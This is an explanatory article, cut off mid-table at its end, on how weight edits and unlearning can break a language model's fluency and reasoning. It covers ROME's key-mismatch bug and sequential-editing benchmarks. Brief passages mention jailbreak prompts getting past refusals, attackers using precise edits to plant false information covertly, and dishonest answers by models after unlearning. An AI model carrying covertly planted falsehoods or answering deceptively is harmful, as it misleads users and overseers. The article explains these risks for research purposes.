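# How changes to a language model's weights can break its reasoning and fluency

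## What is a parameter edit, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers through many small adjustments over a very large body of writing. A parameter edit is a deliberate change to a trained model's weights, meant to alter a specific fact, body of knowledge or behaviour. Engineers make such edits to correct an outdated fact, remove a private person's details, or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

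An edit may do what it was meant to do and still harm the model. The edited model may invent facts, repeat one word until a length limit cuts it off, produce strings of nonsense, or fail at arithmetic it could do before. Most of the evidence about this damage comes from models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters whose weights any researcher can download and change.

### From tokens to hidden states

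Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer then revises these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Take a question about an invented novelist: "In which country was the novelist Maren Tilvik born?" At each layer two components add something to each token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the hidden state for "born" can come to depend on whose birth is in question. A feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as a sum:

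h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here a is attention's contribution and m is the feed-forward network's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which attention mostly moves and combines information across the text, while feed-forward networks often transform it and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A stray token early in an answer therefore becomes part of the input for every later token. This matters most for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they give a final answer.

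### What the weights in a feed-forward layer do

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another by multiplication. A standard feed-forward network has two. The input matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a simple function switches off many of its entries, and the output matrix brings the result back to the original length.

These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which proposes interpreting them as a kind of memory. In this view, each row of the input matrix detects a pattern in the text, such as a phrase that ends with a time range. A matching vector in the output matrix then raises the probability of certain next tokens.

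Meng and colleagues use the words "key" and "value" differently, in a way that suits editing better. They treat the whole output matrix W as the store. The vector k that enters W is the key, and the vector v that W returns is the value, so v = Wk. When the model reaches the last token of "Maren Tilvik", k identifies the novelist and v carries some of her properties, perhaps including her birthplace. To change the fact, an engineer changes W so that the same key returns a different value. This is a useful model of what the layer does, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the retrieval picture as one interpretation.

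The matrix has no separate place for facts about Tilvik. It multiplies the vectors for every token of every text, whether the subject is Estonian novels, tax law or long division. In the small model that Geva and colleagues examined, a single row usually responded to several distinct patterns, and a typical input activated hundreds of rows in each layer.

Barez and colleagues explain that neurons, the individual entries of that longer vector, often respond to concepts a human reader would consider unrelated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggests this happens because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, although the overlapping features then interfere with each other.

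### The edit as an addition

In symbols, a parameter edit replaces W with

W' = W + ΔW

where ΔW is the change. For any key k, the edited matrix returns Wk + ΔWk. Unrelated inputs escape only if ΔWk is zero, or close to it, for their keys.

Changing the value for one key can also change the values for keys that overlap with it, as an example with two-number vectors shows. Suppose that Tilvik's key is (1, 0), and that ΔW moves its value by (0, 2) but leaves the values for keys at right angles to it unchanged. Some unrelated text has the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with Tilvik's, so ΔW unintentionally moves its value by (0, 1.2). Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves far more room to keep them apart, but the model also has far more keys to separate.

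A single edit applies one such change to correct one fact. In sequential editing, engineers apply edits one after another to the same model, so that after t edits the matrix is

W(t) = W(0) + ΔW(1) + ΔW(2) + … + ΔW(t)

In sequential editing, each new change is made to weights that earlier changes have already altered, and the side effects can accumulate. For example, a publisher might correct one birthplace this week and forty publication dates over the following year. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that realistic tests should use a series of updates like this, because facts keep changing after the first correction.

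### Editing a fact and unlearning one

Knowledge editing changes what a model says about a particular fact without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. If the model has learned (Maren Tilvik, born in, Tartu) but she was born in Turku, the edit should change the triple to (Maren Tilvik, born in, Turku). A good edit should also change the model's answer about the country she was born in from Estonia to Finland.

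Unlearning trains the model further so that it no longer produces specified information, and there may be no replacement answer. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish editing, which redirects an input to a new target, from unlearning, which aims to remove the information. The two can overlap, since an engineer can use an editing method with a refusal as the new target, and Hossain and Kagal do almost exactly that.

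Unlearning needs a forget set, which holds the data whose influence the engineer wants to remove, and a retain set, which holds data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *LACUNA* (2026) defines both as pairs of prompts and outputs. After unlearning, the model's answers on the forget set should differ greatly from the original ones, even when someone rephrases the question, while its answers on the retain set should stay close to the originals. Unlearning should also take less compute than retraining.

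*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 200 fictitious authors. Invented people are convenient because the researchers train the model on their biographies and so know exactly where its information about each one came from. They can then try to make the model forget some authors and remember the rest. If Tilvik were one of the authors to be forgotten, questions about her would be part of the forget set and questions about her colleagues part of the retain set.

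Prompting and retrieval can change a model's answers without changing its weights. A developer can put the sentence "Maren Tilvik was born in Turku" into the prompt, or connect the model to a searchable store that supplies it when the question comes up. Deleting the sentence restores the old behaviour. Some authors still count these techniques as knowledge editing. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang et al., 2024), for example, divides the field into methods that modify parameters and methods that preserve them. Only methods in the first group make parameter edits.

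### Five ways an altered model can answer

The table gives five outcomes, each with an invented reply to the question of which country Tilvik was born in. Suppose the original model had answered correctly, from its training data, that she was born in Tartu, Estonia.

| Outcome | What it is | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent refusal | A clear statement that the model has no answer or will not give one | I have no information about where Maren Tilvik was born. |
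| Hallucination | Fluent output that states invented or false content as fact | Maren Tilvik was born in Portugal, where her father kept a lighthouse. |
| Gibberish | Tokens that form no meaningful sentence | orn vel;; Tilk 7 the of)) lampward est |
| Repetition or failure to stop | A word, phrase or passage that recurs, or text that runs on until a limit ends it | Maren Tilvik was born in in in in in in in in … |
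| Fluent text with wrong reasoning | Grammatical steps that do not support the conclusion | Tilvik was born in Tartu. Tartu is in Estonia. Estonia borders Latvia, so she was born in Latvia. |

Gibberish and repetition are easy to spot, but readers will only catch the Portuguese lighthouse if they already know something about Tilvik. The Latvian answer is odder still, because every statement before the conclusion is true. The model still states her birthplace correctly but can't use it to reach the right conclusion. These failures can also occur together in a reasoning trace. A model may begin sensibly, draw a bad inference, and then recheck the same step until it runs out of space.

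In this research, model collapse means a general loss of coherent output or task ability after an edit. Elsewhere in machine learning, it refers to the decline of models trained on AI-generated text. Reasoning collapse means that a model's reasoning trace becomes incoherent, repeats itself or never ends. Some papers also use the term for near-zero accuracy on reasoning tests, which is a different problem because a model can write fluently and still get every answer wrong.

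Perplexity gives a rough number for lost fluency. It measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of one. A perplexity of 20 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If ordinary human writing suddenly looks far more improbable to the edited model than to the original, something general has gone wrong, and Hsueh and colleagues list rising perplexity among the proposed signs of collapse. The measure would not catch the Latvian answer.

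### Intended failure and collateral damage

Gibberish about Maren Tilvik may be a fault or the expected result of the method, depending on what the engineer was trying to do.

After a knowledge edit, the model should answer "Finland" in a normal sentence, so all five outcomes count as failures. Unlearning is harder to judge because some methods deliberately disrupt the model on the forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a method that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction when it processes hazardous text, while keeping them near their original values on harmless text. A confused reply to a hazardous question is therefore expected. *BLADE* (2026) defends non-linguistic output on forgotten material because readers can see that such a reply contains no information, whereas a plausible false answer may mislead them.

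*TULIP* (2026) instead aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Such a model might well guess at Tilvik's birthplace, so even a polite refusal falls short of this goal, though *TULIP* accepts that refusals may be desirable for safety. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, objects both to confabulation and to refusals that hide knowledge the model still has. It calls its aim "honest ignorance". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats dishonest answers after unlearning as a risk to safety and to users' trust. Researchers don't agree on how a model should answer the Tilvik question after unlearning, and a reply that counts as a success in one paper may count as a failure in another.

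If the model that produces nonsense about Tilvik also produces nonsense when a user asks it to add two fractions, that is collateral damage, which no method aims for. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes such damage from intended forgetting when it describes a model's repetition of one word, even on retain-set questions, as "a complete collapse rather than targeted unlearning".

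Some unrelated facts are further from an edit than others. Maini and colleagues test the model on the retain set, then on real authors, then on general facts about the world, each further from what the model was meant to forget. An edit to Tilvik might spoil the model's answers about other Estonian novelists without affecting its answers about fractions.

### Why engineers edit weights anyway

The usual alternative is to correct the training data and train again. Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes too much computation to repeat whenever a fact changes or someone files a request (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Unlearning in LLMs*). A parameter edit is meant to make the same correction with a small fraction of that computation.

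Developers may also face legal pressure to delete information from a model. Maini and colleagues imagine a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on web text may answer questions about this person, who may want it to stop, and rules on the "right to be forgotten" bear on such cases. Lizzo and Heck list copyright disputes, biased reasoning and toxic output as other reasons to remove something from a trained model.

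The argument for removing hazardous knowledge is about security. Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers find prompts that get around the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge cannot provide it even then. They acknowledge that unlearning inherently reduces capability and that knowledge of cyberattacks is also useful to defenders. They therefore suggest that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

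The edited model also needs the same computation per token as before, because W' has the same dimensions as W. A retrieval system, by contrast, has to search its store and feed the model a longer prompt. A correction that sits only in the prompt also leaves the old fact in the weights, which Hossain and Kagal see as a limitation wherever users can access what the model still holds.

Researchers disagree about how much these advantages matter. Ren and colleagues call them potentially misleading because they think the damage comes from how models represent information and that better engineering of the edit will not remove it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that early editing methods had substantial side effects but think recent methods have largely reduced them. They worry more that precise editing would let an attacker plant false information unnoticed.

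## How can a single edit break a whole model?

With early editing methods, a single edit could make a model collapse. The best-documented cases involve Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In 2024, two research teams independently traced these collapses to a mismatch between ROME's code and its published formula.

### How ROME inserts a fact

ROME changes one output matrix in one feed-forward layer, so the engineer must first choose the layer. Meng and colleagues looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Then they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the state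 of the subject's last token at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Feed-forward networks contributed much more to this effect than attention did, and their contribution peaked a few layers later, so the team edited layer 18 of 48.

The second step is to compute a key for the subject. The engineer runs the model on text that ends with "Maren Tilvik" and records the vector that enters the output matrix at the last token of her name. Earlier words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 20 random prefixes, each 5 or 10 tokens long. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. That score combines the success rates on the edited prompt, on paraphrases of it, and on neighbouring subjects whose facts should stay the same.

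Next, an optimiser searches for the value, a vector that makes "Turku" the likely answer when the layer returns it for Tilvik. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Maren Tilvik is a", so that the model still describes her as a novelist. No weights change during this search.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W' = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

- W is the output matrix before the edit, and W' is the matrix after it.
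- kₑ is the subject's averaged key, and vₑ is the value that the search produced.
- vₑ − Wkₑ is the residual, the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one W returns now.
- C is the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys, a matrix that records how strongly their entries occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator is therefore a whole matrix, while the denominator is a single number.

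The formula solves a least-squares problem with one constraint. K holds the keys the layer already handles, V holds their values, and C = KKᵀ. ROME's derivation rests on the assumption that W is already the best linear map from K to V, so WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W' minimizes the total squared error on the old pairs while satisfying W'kₑ = vₑ exactly. The constraint adds one term, so W'C = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives W' − W = Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ. Substituting this into the constraint shows that Λ is the residual, vₑ − Wkₑ, divided by (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ.

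The change is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It moves the value for any other key k by the residual times

(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

This fraction is 1 for Tilvik's own key and should be close to zero for unrelated keys, but a very small denominator would make it large for almost every input.

The first tests of ROME did not reveal this danger. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset they built of false statements, such as one that places a landmark in the wrong city. Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time. The model still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, averages over thousands of edits can easily hide a few that badly damage the model.

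### The search for single-edit collapse

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports a search for single edits that break a model. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama2-7b (7 billion). They used four methods: ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers; MEND, which uses small auxiliary networks to predict the weight change; and fine-tuning with a limit on how far any weight can move. The edits came from the 21,919 records of CounterFact and 10,000 records of ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the original model. The runs took about 43 days on one A100 GPU.

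The researchers measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary English sentences, because running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken far longer. They counted anything above 1,000 as collapse, while the unedited models had perplexities between about 37 and 68. They had first checked on a smaller group of models that high perplexity went with poor benchmark scores.

On CounterFact, single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL (about 0.35% of edits), 85 in GPT-J (about 0.39%) and 21 in Llama2-7b (about 0.10%). These cases came from only 107 different records, because many records broke both GPT models. ROME edits from ZsRE caused no such collapses in GPT-J, so a team testing only on ZsRE could have missed the problem.

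For each model, the researchers then ran three benchmarks on the edited copy with the highest perplexity. In PIQA, the model picks which of two answers makes physical sense. In HellaSwag, it picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a missing final word.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
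| GPT-2 XL, original | 68.39 | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, worst single edit | 179,837.93 | 52.7% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J, original | 50.34 | 75.4% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-J, worst single edit | 184,391.46 | 51.9% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-7b, original | 37.25 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama2-7b, worst single edit | 7,751.07 | 50.9% | 26.1% | 0.1% |

All three models' scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The table shows only the worst cases, but the 30 GPT-J copies with the highest perplexity also scored far below the original on these tasks. In one demonstration, the researchers used ROME to edit GPT-J with the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model then produced meaningless text.

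### Short, common names at the start of a prompt

The edits that broke the two GPT models mostly had subjects that were single, common words at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the", "Minecraft, created by" or "Xbox is a product of". Edits about subjects such as Jon Larsen or Alexander VIII caused no problems. The edits that made Llama2-7b collapse usually involved names that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd."

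To build a harder test set, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new false statements that followed the GPT pattern and kept 1,392 after removing duplicates. Applying each statement to GPT-2 XL as a separate ROME edit pushed the model's perplexity above 1,000 in 469 cases, or about 34%. That is almost a hundred times the rate on CounterFact, which is good evidence that the pattern matters. The pattern cannot be the whole explanation, since about two-thirds of these edits kept perplexity below the threshold.

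The researchers also compared a collapsed copy of Llama2-7b with a stable one and found that the collapsed copy's weights had changed much more. They did not explain why a few facts led to such large changes.

### Two different keys in one formula

*The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) took up that question. It split ROME's update into its numerator and denominator and compared the collapse cases with 1,000 normal ones. The average denominator was 0.04 for collapse cases and 9.60 for normal cases in GPT-2 XL, 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama2-7b. The numerators differed far less. For collapse cases, they were at most about twice as large in the GPT models and were smaller in Llama2-7b.

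The published formula has one key, kₑ, in every position. In ROME's official code, however, Yang and colleagues found two. The code used the averaged, prefixed key inside (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, but a bare key everywhere else, computed without any prefix. With k₀ as the bare key, the code added

ΔW = (vₑ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk₀)

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let C be the identity matrix, so multiplying by C⁻¹ changes nothing. Let the residual have length 1 and the prefixed key be (1, 0). If the code uses this key throughout, the denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the update matrix has a norm (overall size) of 1.

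Now suppose the bare key is (0.01, 1), which is almost perpendicular to (1, 0). With the bare key in the denominator, the denominator is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, and dividing by it gives an update of norm 100.

The oversized update still changes the bare key's value by the intended amount. Only a hundredth of that key lies in the direction that the update affects, so its value moves by 100 × 0.01 = 1. An engineer who checked only the new fact would see a successful edit. But the value for an unrelated key of (0.6, 0.8) moves by 60, when it would have moved by 0.6 if the edit had used the prefixed key throughout. The same matrix processes every token, so the error affects the whole text.

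Using the same key in both places prevents a near-zero denominator because the denominator becomes kᵀC⁻¹k. When C is the identity matrix, this is the key's squared length. Two different keys can both be long and still give a denominator near zero if they are almost at right angles after one is multiplied by C⁻¹.

### Why first tokens are exposed

For most subjects the two keys are similar, and the mistake does little harm. In GPT models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "Jon Larsen plays", the last token of the name follows at least one other token, with or without a prefix. But "France" can be the first token of a prompt, so its bare key comes from a first token while its prefixed key comes from a token in the middle of a text.

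Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL represents first tokens very differently from later ones, even in prompts that did not cause collapse, so the edit did not cause the difference. When they put random text before the collapse prompts, the subjects' keys moved back among the normal ones. Much of this comparison relies on two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional vectors, which can distort distances, but the tiny denominators support the same conclusion.

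Llama2-7b allows a more direct test because its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, puts a special start marker before every input. "France" is therefore never the first token. Editing the records that broke the GPT models normally left Llama2-7b unharmed. After Yang and colleagues removed the marker, ROME edits on such records raised the model's perplexity to at least 16,000. Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b also collapsed when edited without their markers.

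Yang and colleagues suspect that first tokens look so different because they have no other token to draw on. They found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can use information from the whole input, though T5 also differs from GPT models in other ways. They then gave the first token the second token's position embedding, the part of the input that encodes a token's position. This reduced the average perplexity after collapse in GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398, but it barely helped in GPT-J and did not help in Llama2-7b, so position embeddings can explain only part of the effect.

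### The repair and the prefix it needs

Yang and colleagues corrected the code to use the prefixed key throughout and called the result C-ROME (Consistent-ROME). The next table gives the highest perplexity among each model's collapse cases and the share of those edits that produced the new answer.

| Model | Unedited perplexity | Highest with ROME | Highest with C-ROME | C-ROME edit success, bare prompt | C-ROME edit success, prefixed prompt |
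|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 | 5.19% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 | 30.59% | 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 | 18.65% | 12.70% |

The repair prevented collapse in all three models, but most of these edits no longer worked on ordinary prompts. C-ROME attaches the new value to the prefixed key, but typing "France is a part of the" produces the bare key. In the toy example, the repaired update moves the value for the bare key by only 0.01.

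Yang and colleagues therefore added random text before the prompt at test time whenever the prompt began with the subject. Every collapse-case edit to the GPT models then succeeded on the edited prompt, but success rates on paraphrases were only 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J. The prefix did not help Llama2-7b, because its collapse cases follow the other pattern. The method is also awkward in practice, because the software has to detect when a prompt begins with an edited subject and then insert irrelevant words before it.

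### An independent repair

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) reached the same diagnosis in *Rebuilding ROME* while studying long series of edits, in which a model would work well until an edit to one particular fact destroyed it. They called this a "disabling edit". They found nothing in ROME's mathematics that explained the huge updates, so they checked the code and discovered the mixture of keys.

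They tested two repairs. One, r-ROME, uses the prefixed key throughout, as C-ROME does, and the other, p-ROME, uses the bare key throughout. p-ROME is also safe in the toy example, because the key (0.01, 1) has a length of almost exactly 1, which makes the denominator about 1.

Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first each to a fresh copy of the model and then one after another in the same copy. The last column of their results combines the other three.

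| Version | How the edits were made | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | Separately | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME | Separately | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| p-ROME | Separately | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| Original ROME | In sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | In sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
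| p-ROME | In sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

When edits were made in sequence, the original code led to sudden collapse, while r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly. The modest improvement on separate edits depended on the model and did not appear in GPT-2 XL, where the combined score was 89.4 for the original code, 89.2 for r-ROME and 87.2 for p-ROME.

The r-ROME results look better than those for C-ROME, even though the two repairs are essentially the same, because they were tested on different cases. Yang and colleagues tested C-ROME on the cases that had caused collapse, which make up less than half a percent of CounterFact. Gupta and colleagues averaged r-ROME's results over 5,000 records, where a few failed edits hardly affect the score. They also tested p-ROME, which uses bare keys and so doesn't need a prefix at test time, but it did worse than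 r-ROME on paraphrases in both GPT models. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of different first tokens also lie very close together, so a value that p-ROME attaches to "France" at the start of a prompt could also affect prompts that begin with "Scotland".

### What remains after the repair

The sudden collapses after one ROME edit came mainly from an implementation error. Two groups found the same error in the code, and correcting it removed the extreme perplexities without changing the underlying method, so these collapses are weak evidence that any change to a model's weights must damage it. It remains unexplained why Llama2-7b's bare and prefixed keys diverge for names ending in "Jr." or "Ltd."

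The key mismatch in ROME's code cannot explain every collapse in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. The researchers also tested Knowledge Neurons, an older method that alters a few selected neurons, on the first thousand CounterFact records. Single edits frequently caused collapse in all three models. They also applied 107 ordinary edits in sequence to Llama2-7b. Perplexity rose to about 2,170 with constrained fine-tuning and 44,600 with MEND, but was only 99.8 with MEMIT and 37.5 with ROME. After edits from the 107 hard records instead, it reached 68,500 with MEMIT and more than 100 billion with ROME.

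Even a ROME edit that leaves the model fluent can introduce errors. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the racing game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. They warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false. Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after 50 edits and found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning, a difference the automatic measures had missed.

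The repaired method, r-ROME, still degrades a model over many edits. After 5,000 sequential edits, GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one for only 59.5% of neighbouring subjects, where choosing between the two at random would score 50%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines and that the updates keep growing as edits accumulate. They regard this as an inherent limitation of ROME that their repair does not overcome.

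## How many edits can a model take?

Published limits range from a single edit to several thousand, depending on the editing method, its settings, the model, the layers changed, and the test used to judge failure. In tests on one 8-billion-parameter model, Ren and colleagues found that ROME was almost useless after 50 sequential edits and that MEMIT had failed completely by 1,000. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect what the model already knows, the model still gave about 69% of the new answers after more than 1,000 edits.

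### MEMIT and MEND

MEMIT extends ROME from editing one fact to editing many at once, and spreads the change over several consecutive middle layers so that no single matrix has to change as much.

At each of these layers, MEMIT solves a least-squares problem much like ROME's, but without the exact constraint. It adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimises the total, which gives

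ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

- K₁ has one column for each new fact's key.
- R has one column for each new fact's residual at this layer.
- C again summarises the keys of ordinary text, here with a weight that sets how strongly MEMIT protects them.

The formula follows from two equations. The first is ROME's assumption about the original matrix, WC = VKᵀ. The second is W'(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ, where V₁ holds the new values, because the edited matrix must be the best fit for the old and new pairs together. Subtracting W(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) from both sides of the second equation and applying the first gives ΔW(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ, where V₁ − WK₁ is R. Because MEMIT balances old and new errors, it may not fully reach a new value if doing so would disturb many old ones.

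MEND trains a second network to improve on the updates that ordinary fine-tuning makes. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make the desired answer more likely. For one token and one weight matrix, this gradient is a column multiplied by a row, so two vectors describe it completely. The second network turns these vectors into an update that installs the new answer and leaves unrelated answers alone. Training this network takes time, but each edit afterwards is quick. Because the network learns from the unedited model, its updates may suit the model less well once earlier edits have changed the weights.

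### The first measurements of lost ability

Early tests of editing mostly checked the edited facts and their neighbours. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, also tested whether the edited model could still do other work. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B with facts from ZsRE. They then gave the models eight tasks:

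- solving school arithmetic problems
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- answering questions from memory
- answering questions about a passage
- choosing the next reply in a dialogue
- summarising a conversation
- finding names in a text
- judging whether a review is positive

A single edit with Knowledge Neurons reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated from one edit to the next but generally fell as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches of edits did more damage in most cases, even when only one batch was applied.

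Gu and colleagues also measured how much ROME changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. The share of entries in the edited matrix that had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size rose from 20% after one edit to 72.8% after 15. The sum of the absolute changes grew about sevenfold, from 9,079 to 63,248. The researchers conclude that the model overfits to the new facts. Their measurements show that the changes accumulate, but not that overfitting causes the lost abilities.

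Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested more methods and much longer series of edits. Their benchmarks covered general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading comprehension. On Llama-2-7B, most methods preserved the scores for fewer than 20 edits. Knowledge Neurons failed within 10, while PMET, a refinement of MEMIT that also takes attention into account, preserved them for hundreds. The paper is inconsistent about MEND, which one passage lists among the methods that significantly degraded the model, but others rank with PMET as one of the two that best preserved its abilities.

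The researchers also applied 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models, using ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The models then answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect".

In the shorter series, each method affected the different abilities about equally, so arithmetic was not especially fragile. Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly than base models. Safety scores fell after a few dozen edits, but with many methods they were higher again at 100 edits. The researchers suspect that the damage itself caused this rise. If a model scores below chance on a two-way toxicity test, severe damage can move its score up towards chance, which can look like an improvement.

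To test the effect of model size, Li and colleagues edited six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Their headline finding that larger models have fewer side effects therefore depends on the editing method.

### From one edit to more than a thousand

Ren and colleagues tested how well edits survive when a model has to write its own answers. Most of their tests used ZsRE. They applied its first 100 facts as 100 separate edits, as ten series of ten, and as one series of 100. They then edited the whole set in sequence. Each general-purpose model could write up to 50 tokens per answer, and a second language model judged whether the answer matched the reference. Its judgements were the same as human judgements on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

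They reported four measures. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact, and generalization is the same share for paraphrases of those questions. Locality covers unrelated questions, and portability covers questions that require an inference from the new fact.

The table shows reliability for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a more detailed test on ZsRE. Before editing, the model gave the new answers to about 3% of the questions.

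| Sequential edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 0% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 0% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 84% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Full set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% |

A separate test at 100 edits, which grouped facts by how confident the model was about them, fits the same pattern. AlphaEdit's reliability was 84% on high-confidence facts and 79% on the others. MEMIT's was 70% and 62%, ROME's was 6% and 0%, and MEND's was 0% on both. The publisher with forty dates to correct over a year would probably lose most of the corrections with ROME but keep most of them with MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

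After the full ZsRE series, ROME and MEMIT scored 0 on all four measures. AlphaEdit scored 69.49 on reliability and 55.50 on generalization, but its locality score was 8.38, about two-fifths lower than the 14.26 measured before editing. The unedited score was low because the judge compared answers with the reference, and the original model got most of the unrelated questions used to test locality wrong. AlphaEdit's portability score was about 8.6, so the edited model could seldom use a new fact in an inference even when it could repeat it.

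AlphaEdit did worse on WikiData-counterfact, a set of false statements about popular subjects. After the full series of edits, reliability was 30.51 and locality had fallen from 30.19 to 1.33. Testing only on ZsRE would have shown a much smaller loss.

The researchers also tried to teach the same model whole events, such as the founding of a company and the appointment of its head. They used GPT-4o to split each event into triples, so one event could require several edits. Teaching the model a single event with AlphaEdit reduced locality from 56.73 to 40.61 on average, and teaching it the full series reduced locality to 19.96. With ROME, locality again ended at zero. The number of events a model can take may therefore be much lower than the number of edits.

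### Models with 13 and 14 billion parameters

Ren and colleagues repeated the ZsRE test on two larger models. They reported no MEMIT or AlphaEdit results for Qwen3-14B.

| Model and method | Reliability, separate edits | Reliability, full series | Locality, unedited | Locality, full series |
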